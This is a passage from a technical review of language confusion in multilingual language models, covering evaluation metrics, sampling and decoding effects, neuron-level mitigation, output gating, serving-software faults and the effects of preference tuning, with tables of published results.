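Pass rates do not show which languages a model switches to, or whether it favors one of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. (They are not the team that studied off-target translation.) They label every line or word of a model's output by language and calculate p, the share of the output in each language. They then add up one term per language:

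for an expected language: −(1 − p) × log p

for an unexpected language: −p × log p

The total is the Language Confusion Entropy. If a model is supposed to write in German and does so throughout, p is 1 for German and the total is zero. If 90% of its lines are in German and 10% in French, the total is about 0.24, using natural logarithms. If that 10% is divided equally among five languages instead, the total rises to about 0.40. For one-line replies, LPR would be 90% in both cases, even though the second model's switches are less predictable.

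Chen and colleagues applied the measure to the output of eight models from the 2024 benchmark. At line level it agreed closely with LPR, with a rank correlation of −0.83, where −1 would mean that one measure always rises when the other falls. At word level the correlation with WPR was only −0.5, partly because the original word check detects just a few kinds of error, while Chen and colleagues tried to identify the language of every word. Like Marchisio and colleagues, they found more confusion in cross-lingual tests, and the most with the complex prompts.

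They calculate p from the finished text, not from the model's token probabilities, so it cannot detect when a model gave the right answer but came close to using another language, unless that near miss left a trace in the text. Their claim that the measure detects this kind of hidden uncertainty therefore goes too far.

The formula also has a problem when more than one language is expected. For cross-lingual prompts, Chen and colleagues count both the requested language and English, the language of the instruction, as expected. If the user requests German, the formula taken literally gives about 0.69 for output that is half German and half English, but about 4.56 for output that is 99% German and 1% English, which is much closer to the request. The strong correlation with LPR suggests that their actual calculation avoids this problem. Still, it is safest to use the measure as a supplement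 to pass rates, and only in tests where one language is right.

### What automatic checks miss

The benchmark stops each reply at 100 tokens, so it does not count a switch in the third paragraph of an essay. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so 100 tokens can be a long paragraph from one model and a couple of sentences from another. Marchisio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model that tends to answer briefly may have an advantage. Length has a large effect on any all-or-nothing score. If each line independently has a 1% chance of being in the wrong language, a five-line reply passes 95% of the time and a fifty-line reply only 61%.

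Skipping short lines can also hide brief language switches. "Here is your essay:" has four words, so it is too short to be checked with fastText. The word check would probably catch it in a Japanese reply but would miss it in a Spanish one, because Spanish also uses the Latin alphabet.

The same gap exists inside longer lines. fastText will usually still classify a Spanish sentence with two English words in it as Spanish, and the word check cannot detect the English words because they are in the same script. This may be why WPR in Latin-script languages was so high in 2024, at 99% or more on monolingual prompts for every model with a published score. The method used by Marchisio and colleagues could not have found many such errors in these languages, though they believe the errors are rarer there. The checks in *Language Confusion Gate* have the same weakness because they also rely only on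 script.

For languages written in non-Latin scripts, the benchmark's word check detects only English words, so it would miss a Chinese word in an Arabic or Russian sentence. Oh and colleagues saw intrusions of this kind, with Chinese or Cyrillic fragments in replies to their Korean–English prompts, and they still occurred in translations by Qwen3-235B, a large model from 2025. Measuring third-language intrusion requires a separate check.

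Language detectors can confuse closely related languages. Eight of the models tested in 2024 averaged more than 98% on monolingual prompts, and all eight had their lowest score in Indonesian. A detector can easily mistake Indonesian for Malay, so some of the responses counted as errors may be correct Indonesian that was mislabeled. Mislabeling cannot be the full explanation, since Indonesian was Llama 3.1's best language in the cross-lingual test, at 97.1%. Chen and colleagues report that models tend to confuse languages whose words group meanings in similar ways, but some of that confusion may come from the detector if it also mixes up similar languages.

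The problem is worse for languages with little written text. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) describes an attempt to collect text in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, from commercial models. GlotLID, a detector built for many languages, recognized 89% of Gemini's Hausa texts as Hausa, but only 63% of its Fongbe texts as Fongbe. For GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 100% and 53%. The detector most often labeled the remaining Fongbe texts as English, Yoruba or French. Some probably contained English or French, and others may have been in a language related to Fongbe. Someone who reads Fongbe would have to check the texts to determine how many of the failures were the model's and how many were the detector's.

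Automatic checks also raise false alarms. The Qwen team chose not to use the Language Confusion Benchmark, partly because its detector makes mistakes and partly because some prompts call for a natural mix of languages. A language model could in principle tell an error from a loanword, which is presumably why Kuang and colleagues used one as a judge, but *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* describes such judges as unreliable.

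An average over languages can hide a failure in one of them, even when the detector works. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average monolingual LCPR of 65.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small base model. The model scored 94.3% in Russian but only 2.0% in Hindi.

The benchmark also contains only single messages. It has no conversations in which the user changes language, no questions in one non-English language about a document in another, and no sentences that mix two languages. A model can score 99% and still answer in the wrong language in all of these situations, where it is harder to tell which language the user wants.

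## How a single wrong-language word gets sampled

An assistant writes one token at a time, so every language switch starts with a single token in the wrong language. Sometimes the model gives the highest probability to a token in the right language, but random sampling picks a less likely token from another language. At other times, the wrong-language token is the most likely choice. Sampling that favors likely tokens more strongly makes the first kind of error rarer, but it does not prevent the second.

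### From scores to a random draw

At each step, the model calculates a score, or logit, for every token on its list. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over every token on the list. T is the temperature, which can be set by whoever runs the model. A low temperature increases the advantage of the most likely tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. The formula is undefined at zero, but by convention a temperature of zero means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

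Nucleus sampling then excludes unlikely tokens. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set, called the nucleus, whose probabilities add up to at least p, another setting. It scales up the probabilities in the nucleus so that they add up to 100%, and draws one token.

Marchisio and colleagues work through the example of "the quick brown", with only five possible next tokens and p set to 0.75.

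| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Chance of being drawn at T = 1 | Chance of being drawn at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 36.5% | 41.8% | 66.0% |
| dog | 0.20 | 21.0% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| cube | −0.10 | 15.6% | 17.9% | 12.1% |
| Chinese word for "fox" | −0.20 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 0% |
| after | −0.30 | 12.8% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the three most likely tokens add up to 73.1%, just short of the 75% threshold, so the nucleus also includes the fourth token, the Chinese word, which then has a 16.2% chance of being sampled. At a temperature of 0.5, the same three tokens add up to 84.7%, so the Chinese word is excluded. Lowering p to 0.7 at a temperature of 1 would also exclude it.

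The program can draw the Chinese word because no single English word is probable enough to exclude it. If "fox" had a probability of 75%, the program could draw only "fox".

### Where switches begin

Marchisio and colleagues looked for similar situations in real replies. They had Command R write 100 tokens for each of 15 Chinese prompts, with a temperature of 0.7 and p at 0.75. Five of the replies contained unwanted English. The researchers found nine confusion points, the positions where the first wrong-language token appears. At one of them, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token, but it had a 22.1% chance and the program drew it.

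The researchers recorded the size of the nucleus and the entropy at all 1,500 positions. Entropy, the sum of −P × log P over the candidate tokens, is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. At the confusion points, the nucleus averaged 3.56 tokens, compared with 1.61 elsewhere, and entropy averaged 1.228, compared with 0.356. The uncertainty was concentrated at the points where the language changed, and replies with a switch were no more uncertain overall than replies without one.

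This fits the fox example, but nine points from five replies are very little evidence. If one nucleus had contained twelve tokens instead of three, the average would have been one token higher. The study also covers only one model, one language and one pair of settings.

Part of the difference would appear in any such study. When the nucleus has only one token, the program has to take it, so an unlikely word in any language can only come from a position with several candidates. Comparing the confusion points with other positions where the nucleus was equally large would be more informative, because it would show how often uncertainty leads to a switch rather than just a different Chinese word.

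Chance is also not the whole explanation, because the wrong-language token can be the model's top choice. The Qwen team's *Language Confusion Gate* reports that this was true for Qwen3-8B at 56.74% of confusion points, which it defines as positions where the program could draw a token in another language, whether or not it did.

The Qwen team found one reason why the wrong token can score highly. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and its current state as another vector. The token's score, or logit, is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which measures how closely they point the same way. The state is the same for every candidate, so if two tokens fit equally well, the one with the longer vector scores higher.

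In Qwen3-8B, the longest 5% of token vectors included 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6% of tokens in Latin letters and only 0.14% of tokens in all other scripts. Each figure would be about 5% if script made no difference. This gives a Chinese word an advantage over Hebrew or Thai words, even in a Hebrew or Thai sentence. At one confusion point, dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten.

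The team acknowledges that vector length can explain only some switches. Chinese and English tokens both tend to have long vectors, so length cannot explain switches between those two languages. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has no Chinese or Japanese tokens among the 5% of its tokens with the longest vectors, yet Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew.

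Marchisio and colleagues suspect that switching also happens because models see some words in other languages too rarely in training to give them a high probability when they fit. They think preference tuning may make the problem worse by lowering the probability of common words.

### What temperature and beam search change

If switches come from unlucky draws, a lower temperature should prevent them. Marchisio and colleagues tested this on Command R with p at 0.75. The table shows pass rates in percent. The word-level rates cover only the six languages with non-Latin scripts.

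| Temperature | Monolingual WPR | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 68.1 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 68.1 |
| 0.5 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| 1 | 86.5 | 96.8 | 80.1 | 64.0 |

A temperature of 1 clearly produces more stray words, especially in Japanese and Chinese, where the monolingual WPR fell to about 75%. In Arabic it stayed at 95.9%. (The paper's text puts the average at temperature 1 at 83.5%, but the six language scores in its table average 86.5%, so the higher figure is probably right.)

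Lowering the temperature below 0.7 brings little further improvement. In the five repeated runs of the monolingual test, Command R's WPR varied between 95.1% and 96.5%, so the small differences at low temperatures could be noise. Reducing p from 0.75 to 0.1 also raised the monolingual WPR only slightly, from 96.3% to 97.4%.

Temperature hardly affects how often whole lines appear in the wrong language. Even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, about a third of Command R's cross-lingual replies had such a line. Similarly, greedy decoding reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%, as expected of a model whose top choice at a confusion point is usually wrong.

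Greedy decoding also has a cost. It tends to produce repetitive, lower-quality text, which is why developers introduced random sampling in the first place.

Beam search develops several versions of a reply side by side and keeps the ones with the highest total probability. A foreign word that makes the rest of the sentence improbable can then lose to a better alternative. For Command R, increasing the number of versions from one to ten raised the monolingual WPR from 97.8% to 99.0%. But it lowered the cross-lingual LPR from 74.1% to 68.4%, and from 73.9% to 65.6% in languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Arabic and Japanese. A likely reason is that a reply written entirely in English can have a higher total probability than one in the requested language.

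Marchisio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that beam search is always better than nucleus sampling on cross-lingual LPR. This conclusion is doubtful. Beam search that keeps only one version is the same as greedy decoding, yet cross-lingual LPR for greedy decoding is 74.1% in the beam-search results and 68.1% in the temperature results. This unexplained gap is as large as the effect of beam search, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Within the beam-search results, more lines were in the wrong language when beam search kept more versions.

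### How one token affects the rest of a line

A stray word influences every prediction after it. In the model's training text, English words are usually followed by more English, so one stray English word makes another more likely. The same effect probably explains why Mixtral's answer about the uses of oil stayed in German after its first German word.

One wrong-language word does not always switch the rest of the reply. Command R went back to Korean right after writing "would", presumably because the Korean sentences before it outweighed one English word. A wrong word at the very start of a reply is more likely to switch the rest, because there is no earlier text in the reply to favor the right language.

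Ercong Nie, Helmut Schmid and Hinrich Schütze, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested how much depends on this one token. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it fine-tuned on multilingual examples, which rarely switches language. Whenever the original model switched language, they replaced the token at the confusion point with the one the multilingual version produced for the same prompt.

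Correcting confusion points raised the average LPR on monolingual prompts from 36.5% to 68.9%, closing about half of the gap to the multilingual version's 96.8%. The gain was large in Italian (from 34% to 86%) and Vietnamese (from 11% to 62%), but smaller in Turkish (from 33% to 50%) and Korean (from 23% to 45%). Where the correction failed, the model presumably returned to English later in the reply.

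The experiment is probably better evidence about the first word of a reply than about slips in the middle of a sentence. Before the correction, 39.9% of Llama's lines were in the right language, hardly more than the 36.5% of replies that passed. Most failed replies must therefore have been in the wrong language almost throughout, with the confusion point at or near the beginning. In these replies, changing one early token often changed the language of the whole answer.

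### Tracing the switch inside Llama 3 8B

Nie and colleagues then looked for where in the model the switch originates. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each adding to the previous layer's result. Only the last layer's result determines the next token. The researchers used TunedLens, a tool that estimates which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped at an earlier layer. For prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish, they counted how many of the top ten tokens at each layer were in English and how many were in the prompt's language.

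English tokens led in the early and middle layers, whether or not the reply was correct. In correct replies, tokens in the prompt's language rose steeply in the last few layers and overtook the English ones. Just before a switch, this late rise did not occur, and English tokens stayed ahead.

The final-layer result is unsurprising, since an English token is bound to be a strong candidate where the model goes on to write one. The earlier layers are more informative because they were similar in both cases. English was the leading language there even when the reply was in perfect Arabic or Chinese, so the error seems to be a failure to switch to the right language in the last layers.

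To test this, the researchers turned to individual neurons. A neuron in this kind of model is a small unit that adds a fixed pattern to the model's state, more strongly or more weakly depending on the text. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them in each layer. The researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to the token at a confusion point:

importance = log P(token, with the neuron's contribution) − log P(token, without it)

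The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The researchers selected 100 neurons in three ways and set their activity to zero while the model wrote. Without this change, an average of 35.7% of lines were in the right language across 14 languages. Switching off the neurons with the highest total importance raised the share to 67.1%, while switching off those that were most often important had no effect.

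The best method was to compare the model with its multilingual fine-tuned version and switch off the neurons whose importance dropped most after the fine-tuning. This raised the share of correct lines to 77.8%. The result is stronger evidence than the layer measurements because it shows that changing a few neurons changes the language of the output.

The improvement was uneven:

| Language | Original | 100 neurons off | Multilingual version |
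|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74.3 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Chinese | 24.0 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Russian | 28.2 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| Turkish | 37.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 40.3 | 100.0 |

The edited model came within five points of the multilingually fine-tuned model in only three of the 14 languages (Portuguese, Chinese and Italian). A preprint of the study described the results as equal to multilingual fine-tuning for most languages. The published version says "many languages", which still overstates the results.

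The side effects also varied by language. Sentiment classification barely changed, and fluency, as measured by another model, improved slightly. On a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 44.9%. But it fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30%, no better than guessing, in Russian, while it rose from 46% to 52% in Turkish.

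The method is more useful as an explanation than as a remedy. Choosing the best neurons requires a multilingual version of the same model, and a developer who has that version could use it instead. The developer might still prefer the edited model, because the multilingual version sometimes added stray HTML tags to its answers, apparently copied from its training examples, and the edited model did not.

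### Steering and filtering the output

Other methods also change the model's internal state but do not need a second model. *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention* (Yunfan, Zou and colleagues, 2025) identifies a direction in the internal state, called the language vector, that corresponds to the language of the output. The method estimates how prompts shift the state along this direction, then adjusts the state while the model writes so that the reply comes out in the desired language. It needs no labeled examples, and it reduced language confusion in the paper's tests.

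Steering a model's internal state can also damage the content of its answers. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* reports that earlier steering methods reduced performance on other tasks. Its own method computes language vectors from texts available in many languages, so that the language varies but the meaning doesn't. In tests on 18 languages, it reduced language confusion and preserved task performance. A person or program must still decide which language the reply should be in, which is easy for an Arabic question but not for a sentence that is half Korean.

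A filter can instead act on the list of candidate tokens. The Qwen team's Language Confusion Gate is a small network that reads the model's final internal state before each token and predicts which of four groups of tokens are acceptable next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin letters, symbols, and everything else. The gate blocks a group it rejects if a token from that group could be sampled. Without changing the model, the team trained the gate on about 78,000 examples in more than 200 languages, using the model's own predictions after correcting them for vector length.

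The gate worked much better than greedy decoding. It cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share with stray Latin letters fell from 8.4% to 2.9%. Translation quality and accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test stayed about the same. The share of programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 86.7% to 84.4%, but GPT-OSS improved by a similar amount.

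The main drawback is that the gate also blocks some foreign words that belong in the text. It would have allowed the English words in 86.7% of the translations where human annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used English naturally. In a set of texts where Latin letters can be appropriate, 38.4% of human translations contained them, compared with 46.3% of the model's translations without the gate and 25.9% with it. Blocking these words would matter most in an assistant that explains software or teaches a language.

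The gate also cannot separate languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish. It never blocks the "everything else" group, so it cannot stop a Cyrillic fragment in a Korean reply, one of the third-language intrusions that Oh and colleagues observed.

Changing the prompt is simpler than any of these methods, but the results can be poor. The Qwen team tried a prompt that explained language confusion and gave an example of it. For Qwen3-8B, stray Chinese and Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Marchisio and colleagues instead began each prompt with one sample question and answer in a language other than the one under test. Command R's cross-lingual LPR rose from 68.1% to 82.9%, but its monolingual LPR fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. Its monolingual LPR in English fell from 99.5% to 5.5%, apparently because the model copied the language of the sample. Yunfan and colleagues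 note that examples also take up space in the prompt, and that fine-tuning, the usual alternative, requires a lot of data. *TLPO* tries to make fine-tuning more precise by correcting individual tokens rather than whole replies.

### Faults in the serving software

A model can also start switching languages when nothing about its training has changed. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonsensical answers, some mixing Spanish and English. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an update meant to improve the service. Models represent tokens as numbers, and after the update the system chose slightly wrong numbers. This happened because the inference kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's calculations, gave incorrect results on some configurations of graphics chips. The problem stopped after OpenAI fixed the software.

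OpenAI explained the nonsense in general and did not mention Spanish. Still, the token list contains words from many languages, so a program that picks the wrong numbers can easily mix languages.

On August 25, 2025, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on some of its Claude servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists three separate faults that intermittently reduced the quality of Claude's answers during those weeks.

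A researcher who tests a commercial assistant over the internet is testing the serving software as well as the model. If stray Chinese characters suddenly become more common, the cause could be new training or a server fault, and the replies alone may not show which. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by running different versions of an open model on the same software with the same settings.

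Routine changes to serving software need not cause much switching. Many operators store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and money. Marchisio and colleagues compared Command R+ at its normal 16-bit precision with a 4-bit version, running each five times. The average monolingual LPR was 99.3% at 16 bits and 99.4% at 4 bits, while the cross-lingual LPR fell from 91.0% to 90.1%.

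## What preference tuning does to the probability of other languages

Preference tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, so it can make wrong-language tokens more or less likely even when nobody designed the training data with language in mind. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the easiest method to analyze because its formula is written directly in terms of the probabilities of whole answers.

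### What the DPO loss rewards

Each DPO training item has a prompt, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which for one item is:

loss = −log σ(β × [(log π(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁺)) − (log π(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁻))])

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before DPO began. The function σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−u) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. β, often set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs.

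Before training, π and π₀ are equal, so the part in square brackets is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and the rejected answer's by 10. The part in brackets is now −2 + 10 = 8. Multiplying by β gives 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss drops to 0.371, even though the chosen answer is only about one-seventh as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 8 and the rejected answer's had not changed, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

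Such falls in probability are common in practice. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2024) describes a tendency for the chosen and rejected answers to both become less likely during DPO, while tokens that appear in neither become more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen and rejected answers the model had not seen in training also became less likely.

Yan and colleagues explain the fall by comparing how sensitive the loss is to each answer's probability. The slope for the rejected answer divided by the slope for the chosen answer is −π(y⁺) ÷ π(y⁻), where π(y⁺) is the probability of the chosen answer and π(y⁻) that of the rejected one. If the chosen answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, a small change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss 100 times as much as an equal change in the chosen answer's. As training continues, it does more to suppress rejected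 answers and less to promote chosen ones.

This imbalance can't be the full explanation, because it disappears in log-probabilities, where the two slopes are always equal and opposite. The chosen answer's probability falls because the two answers usually share many words and patterns, as Yan and colleagues also point out. A change to the model that makes one answer much less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

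### Where the freed probability can go

Probabilities add up to 100%, so when both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked these gains in a very simple setting. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, each containing a statement, to prefer one single-word reply to another. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Most of the notable gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

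The result was worse when the two replies had similar meanings. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". Similarly, training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose answers were most similar in the model's internal states prevented this drop.

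According to Razin and colleagues, the tokens that gain probability are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Whatever the two tokens have in common, such as the negative meaning of "No" and "Never", cancels out. Their experiments did not involve different languages, but the same reasoning suggests that if both tokens are Korean, their language would largely cancel out, and nothing in the pair would keep the freed probability within Korean. If the chosen token is Korean and the rejected one is English, the difference should favor Korean.

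*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of where probability could go. A model has three possible answers. Before training, it gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The only training pair ranks the first answer above the second. If a and b are the new probabilities of the first and second answers, the loss is log(1 + (b ÷ a)^β), which is zero whenever b is zero. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has zero loss, although the training pair didn't include the third answer.

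The example proves that the loss permits this outcome, but not that training would lead to it. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the probability of a response outside the training pairs rose from 0.11 to 0.23. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, the chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to responses that appeared in no pair. That simulation repeated the same few pairs for 500 rounds, whereas developers typically go through their preference data once. The effect was also much weaker when the model was already likely to produce both responses in a pair.

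Evidence also suggests that DPO concentrates probability instead of scattering it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO takes probability from nearly all responses and adds it to the one that was already most likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a shift toward responses outside the training data. Both can happen at once, because the most likely response may not be in any training pair.

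In a Korean reply, squeezing makes a language switch less likely if the most likely next token is Korean, and more likely if it is English or Chinese. The Qwen team found that the most likely token at a confusion point is often in the wrong language.

Marchisio and colleagues found that stray words became more common after they preference-tuned Command R. They suggest that the tuning may have made common English words less likely, which would make rare and unseen tokens relatively more likely. They present this as a plausible idea that needs testing, and it has several weaknesses.

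One limitation is that they do not name the preference-tuning algorithm they used. Their argument brings in DPO only by citing other researchers' work, including the studies by Yan and Xu. Methods other than DPO may not have the same problem. Yan and colleagues calculate that the imbalance between chosen and rejected answers does not arise when a developer trains a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning that follows usually also penalizes the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. In the example with three answers, Xu and colleagues show that this penalty would keep the third answer's probability at zero.

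The stray words that Marchisio and colleagues counted in Arabic, Japanese and other non-Latin scripts were English. If English-only tuning made common English words less likely everywhere, Japanese replies should have contained fewer of them, not more.

Finally, a small gain for many rare tokens would rarely show up in the output. If a model spread 10% of its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, each would gain 0.0001%, and nucleus sampling would normally exclude them all. A drop in the leading token's probability is more likely to cause a switch. Suppose the right word has a probability of 80% and the nucleus threshold p is 0.75, so the model can draw only that word. If tuning lowers the word's probability to 70%, the nucleus must include at least one more token, which could be in another language. This version of the hypothesis is more plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it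 by comparing token probabilities at confusion points before and after preference tuning.

### Tuning Command R in stages

Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R in two ways and measured the results after each stage. One version had English-only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by English-only preference tuning, and the other used multilingual data at both stages. The table shows line-level and word-level pass rates (LPR and WPR) in percent. The last row is the untuned base model, given five sample questions and answers before each prompt.

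| Version of Command R Base | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| English SFT, then English preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |
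| No tuning, five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Preference tuning raised the line-level pass rate (LPR) in three of the four comparisons with the preceding SFT stage, by as much as 11.2 points. In the fourth, English-only tuning on monolingual prompts, LPR fell by 3.5 points. The word-level pass rate (WPR) fell in all four comparisons, by between 2.1 and 5.3 points.

The falls in WPR are all larger than the variation between repeated runs of the released Command R, so chance in sampling the replies probably doesn't explain them. But the researchers seem to have trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much retraining would change the results.

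At the level of whole lines, the languages of the training data mattered more than the training method. English SFT lowered monolingual LPR by 8.4 points, and English preference tuning then lowered it by less than half that amount. Arabic LPR fell from 94.9% to 54.1% after English SFT and stayed there after preference tuning. Hindi LPR fell from 81.0% to 59.6% after SFT and to 46.0% after preference tuning. With multilingual data, LPR was close to 99% after both stages.

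Even English-only preference tuning helped on cross-lingual prompts. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that learning to follow English instructions such as "Reply in Turkish" matters most here. That would also explain why the multilingual version had no advantage over the English one after SFT (78.2% against 78.3%).

The increase in stray words was uneven across languages. After English preference tuning, monolingual WPR fell from 100% to 89.6% in Russian and from 92.3% to 85.0% in Chinese. In the multilingual version, nearly all of the decrease came from Russian (99.0% to 91.8%) and Korean (97.9% to 93.0%), while the other four languages hardly changed. A general loss of probability for common words would not obviously produce this pattern.

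WPR on cross-lingual prompts is harder to compare before and after preference tuning because it covers only replies that pass the line check. Tuning helped more replies pass, and some of the additional ones may have answered harder prompts, where stray words are more likely. Multiplying each language's LPR by its WPR avoids this problem by giving the approximate share of all replies with no detected error of either kind. For the six languages with non-Latin scripts, preference tuning raised the average share on cross-lingual prompts, which explicitly request a language, from about 70% to 75% in the English version and from 74% to 79% in the multilingual one, despite the lower WPR. On monolingual prompts, the share fell from about 64% to 57% in the English version and from 94% to 93% in the multilingual one.

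The untuned model, given five examples in the prompt, did better than every tuned version. The examples were in languages other than the one being tested, so the model could not simply copy their language. Its WPR was 100% on monolingual prompts and 99.7% on cross-lingual ones, which suggests that answering questions does not inevitably produce stray words. Tuning seems to have introduced most of them, and SFT caused part of the increase.

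The experiment does not test multilingual SFT followed by English-only preference tuning. This combination would be useful to developers because it would show whether English preference data can undo the benefits of a multilingual first stage. In the multilingual version, half of the preference data was non-English, compared with a tenth of the SFT data, so the later improvement may be due to the language mix rather than preference tuning itself. Replacing preference tuning with more SFT would help separate the two effects.

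### Base models and finished assistants

Other comparisons cover only the base model and the finished assistant, not the training stages in between. Marchisio and colleagues compared four base models with the assistants that Meta and Cohere built from them. The table shows monolingual LPR in percent, both as an average over 15 languages and for Korean alone.

| Model | Base, all languages | Assistant, all languages | Base, Korean | Assistant, Korean |
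|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5 | 48.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Command R | 86.3 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
| Command R+ | 82.1 | 99.2 | 92.1 | 100.0 |

Both Llama base models continued in Korean every time, but neither tuned assistant replied entirely in Korean. The assistants could probably still write Korean, since the tuned Llama 3 occasionally did so when an English prompt requested it. Tuning had the opposite effect on Cohere's models.

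These figures cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the Llama results to English-centered tuning and cite their own experiment as support. In that experiment, English-only tuning also lowered Command R's LPR, but only by about 12 points in total, compared with 49 points for both Llama models. Something else in Meta's training, or a much larger amount of English tuning, must account for the rest.

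A stronger base model can be less consistent. Command R+ is the stronger of the two Cohere models, but its base version was less consistent than Command R's. Llama 3's base version was also less consistent than Llama 2's.

The comparison by Oh and colleagues shows that tuning does not always push a model toward English. On prompts that mixed Korean and English, the tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo did better than their base models when the expected language was Korean and worse when it was English. Llama's bias was toward English, and this difference between models is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference tuning in itself favors one language. The tuned versions had gone through both SFT and a preference stage, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

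### Third-language intrusions at each stage

Oh and colleagues also measured third-language intrusions, this time testing OLMo separately after each stage. They looked for characters from scripts such as Cyrillic, Japanese, Arabic, Hindi and Thai in replies to questions that mixed Korean and English. They did not count Chinese characters, because Korean writers sometimes use them. The table shows the percentage of replies with at least one intrusion, grouped by the language that supplied the question's grammar.

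| Model | Training after the base stage | Korean grammar | English grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Base | None | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 3.1 | SFT | 1.88 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3.1 | SFT and DPO | 7.77 | 3.45 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 10.25 | 3.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 Base | None | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | SFT and preference tuning | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| QwQ | RLVR | 9.42 | 0.51 |

On the questions with Korean grammar, OLMo gave 2 affected replies out of roughly 850 before SFT, 16 after SFT and 66 after DPO. More than half of the 66 contained Cyrillic. In one, the model was explaining Liberation Day in Korean and wrote the word for colonialism in a mixture of Cyrillic and Korean letters.

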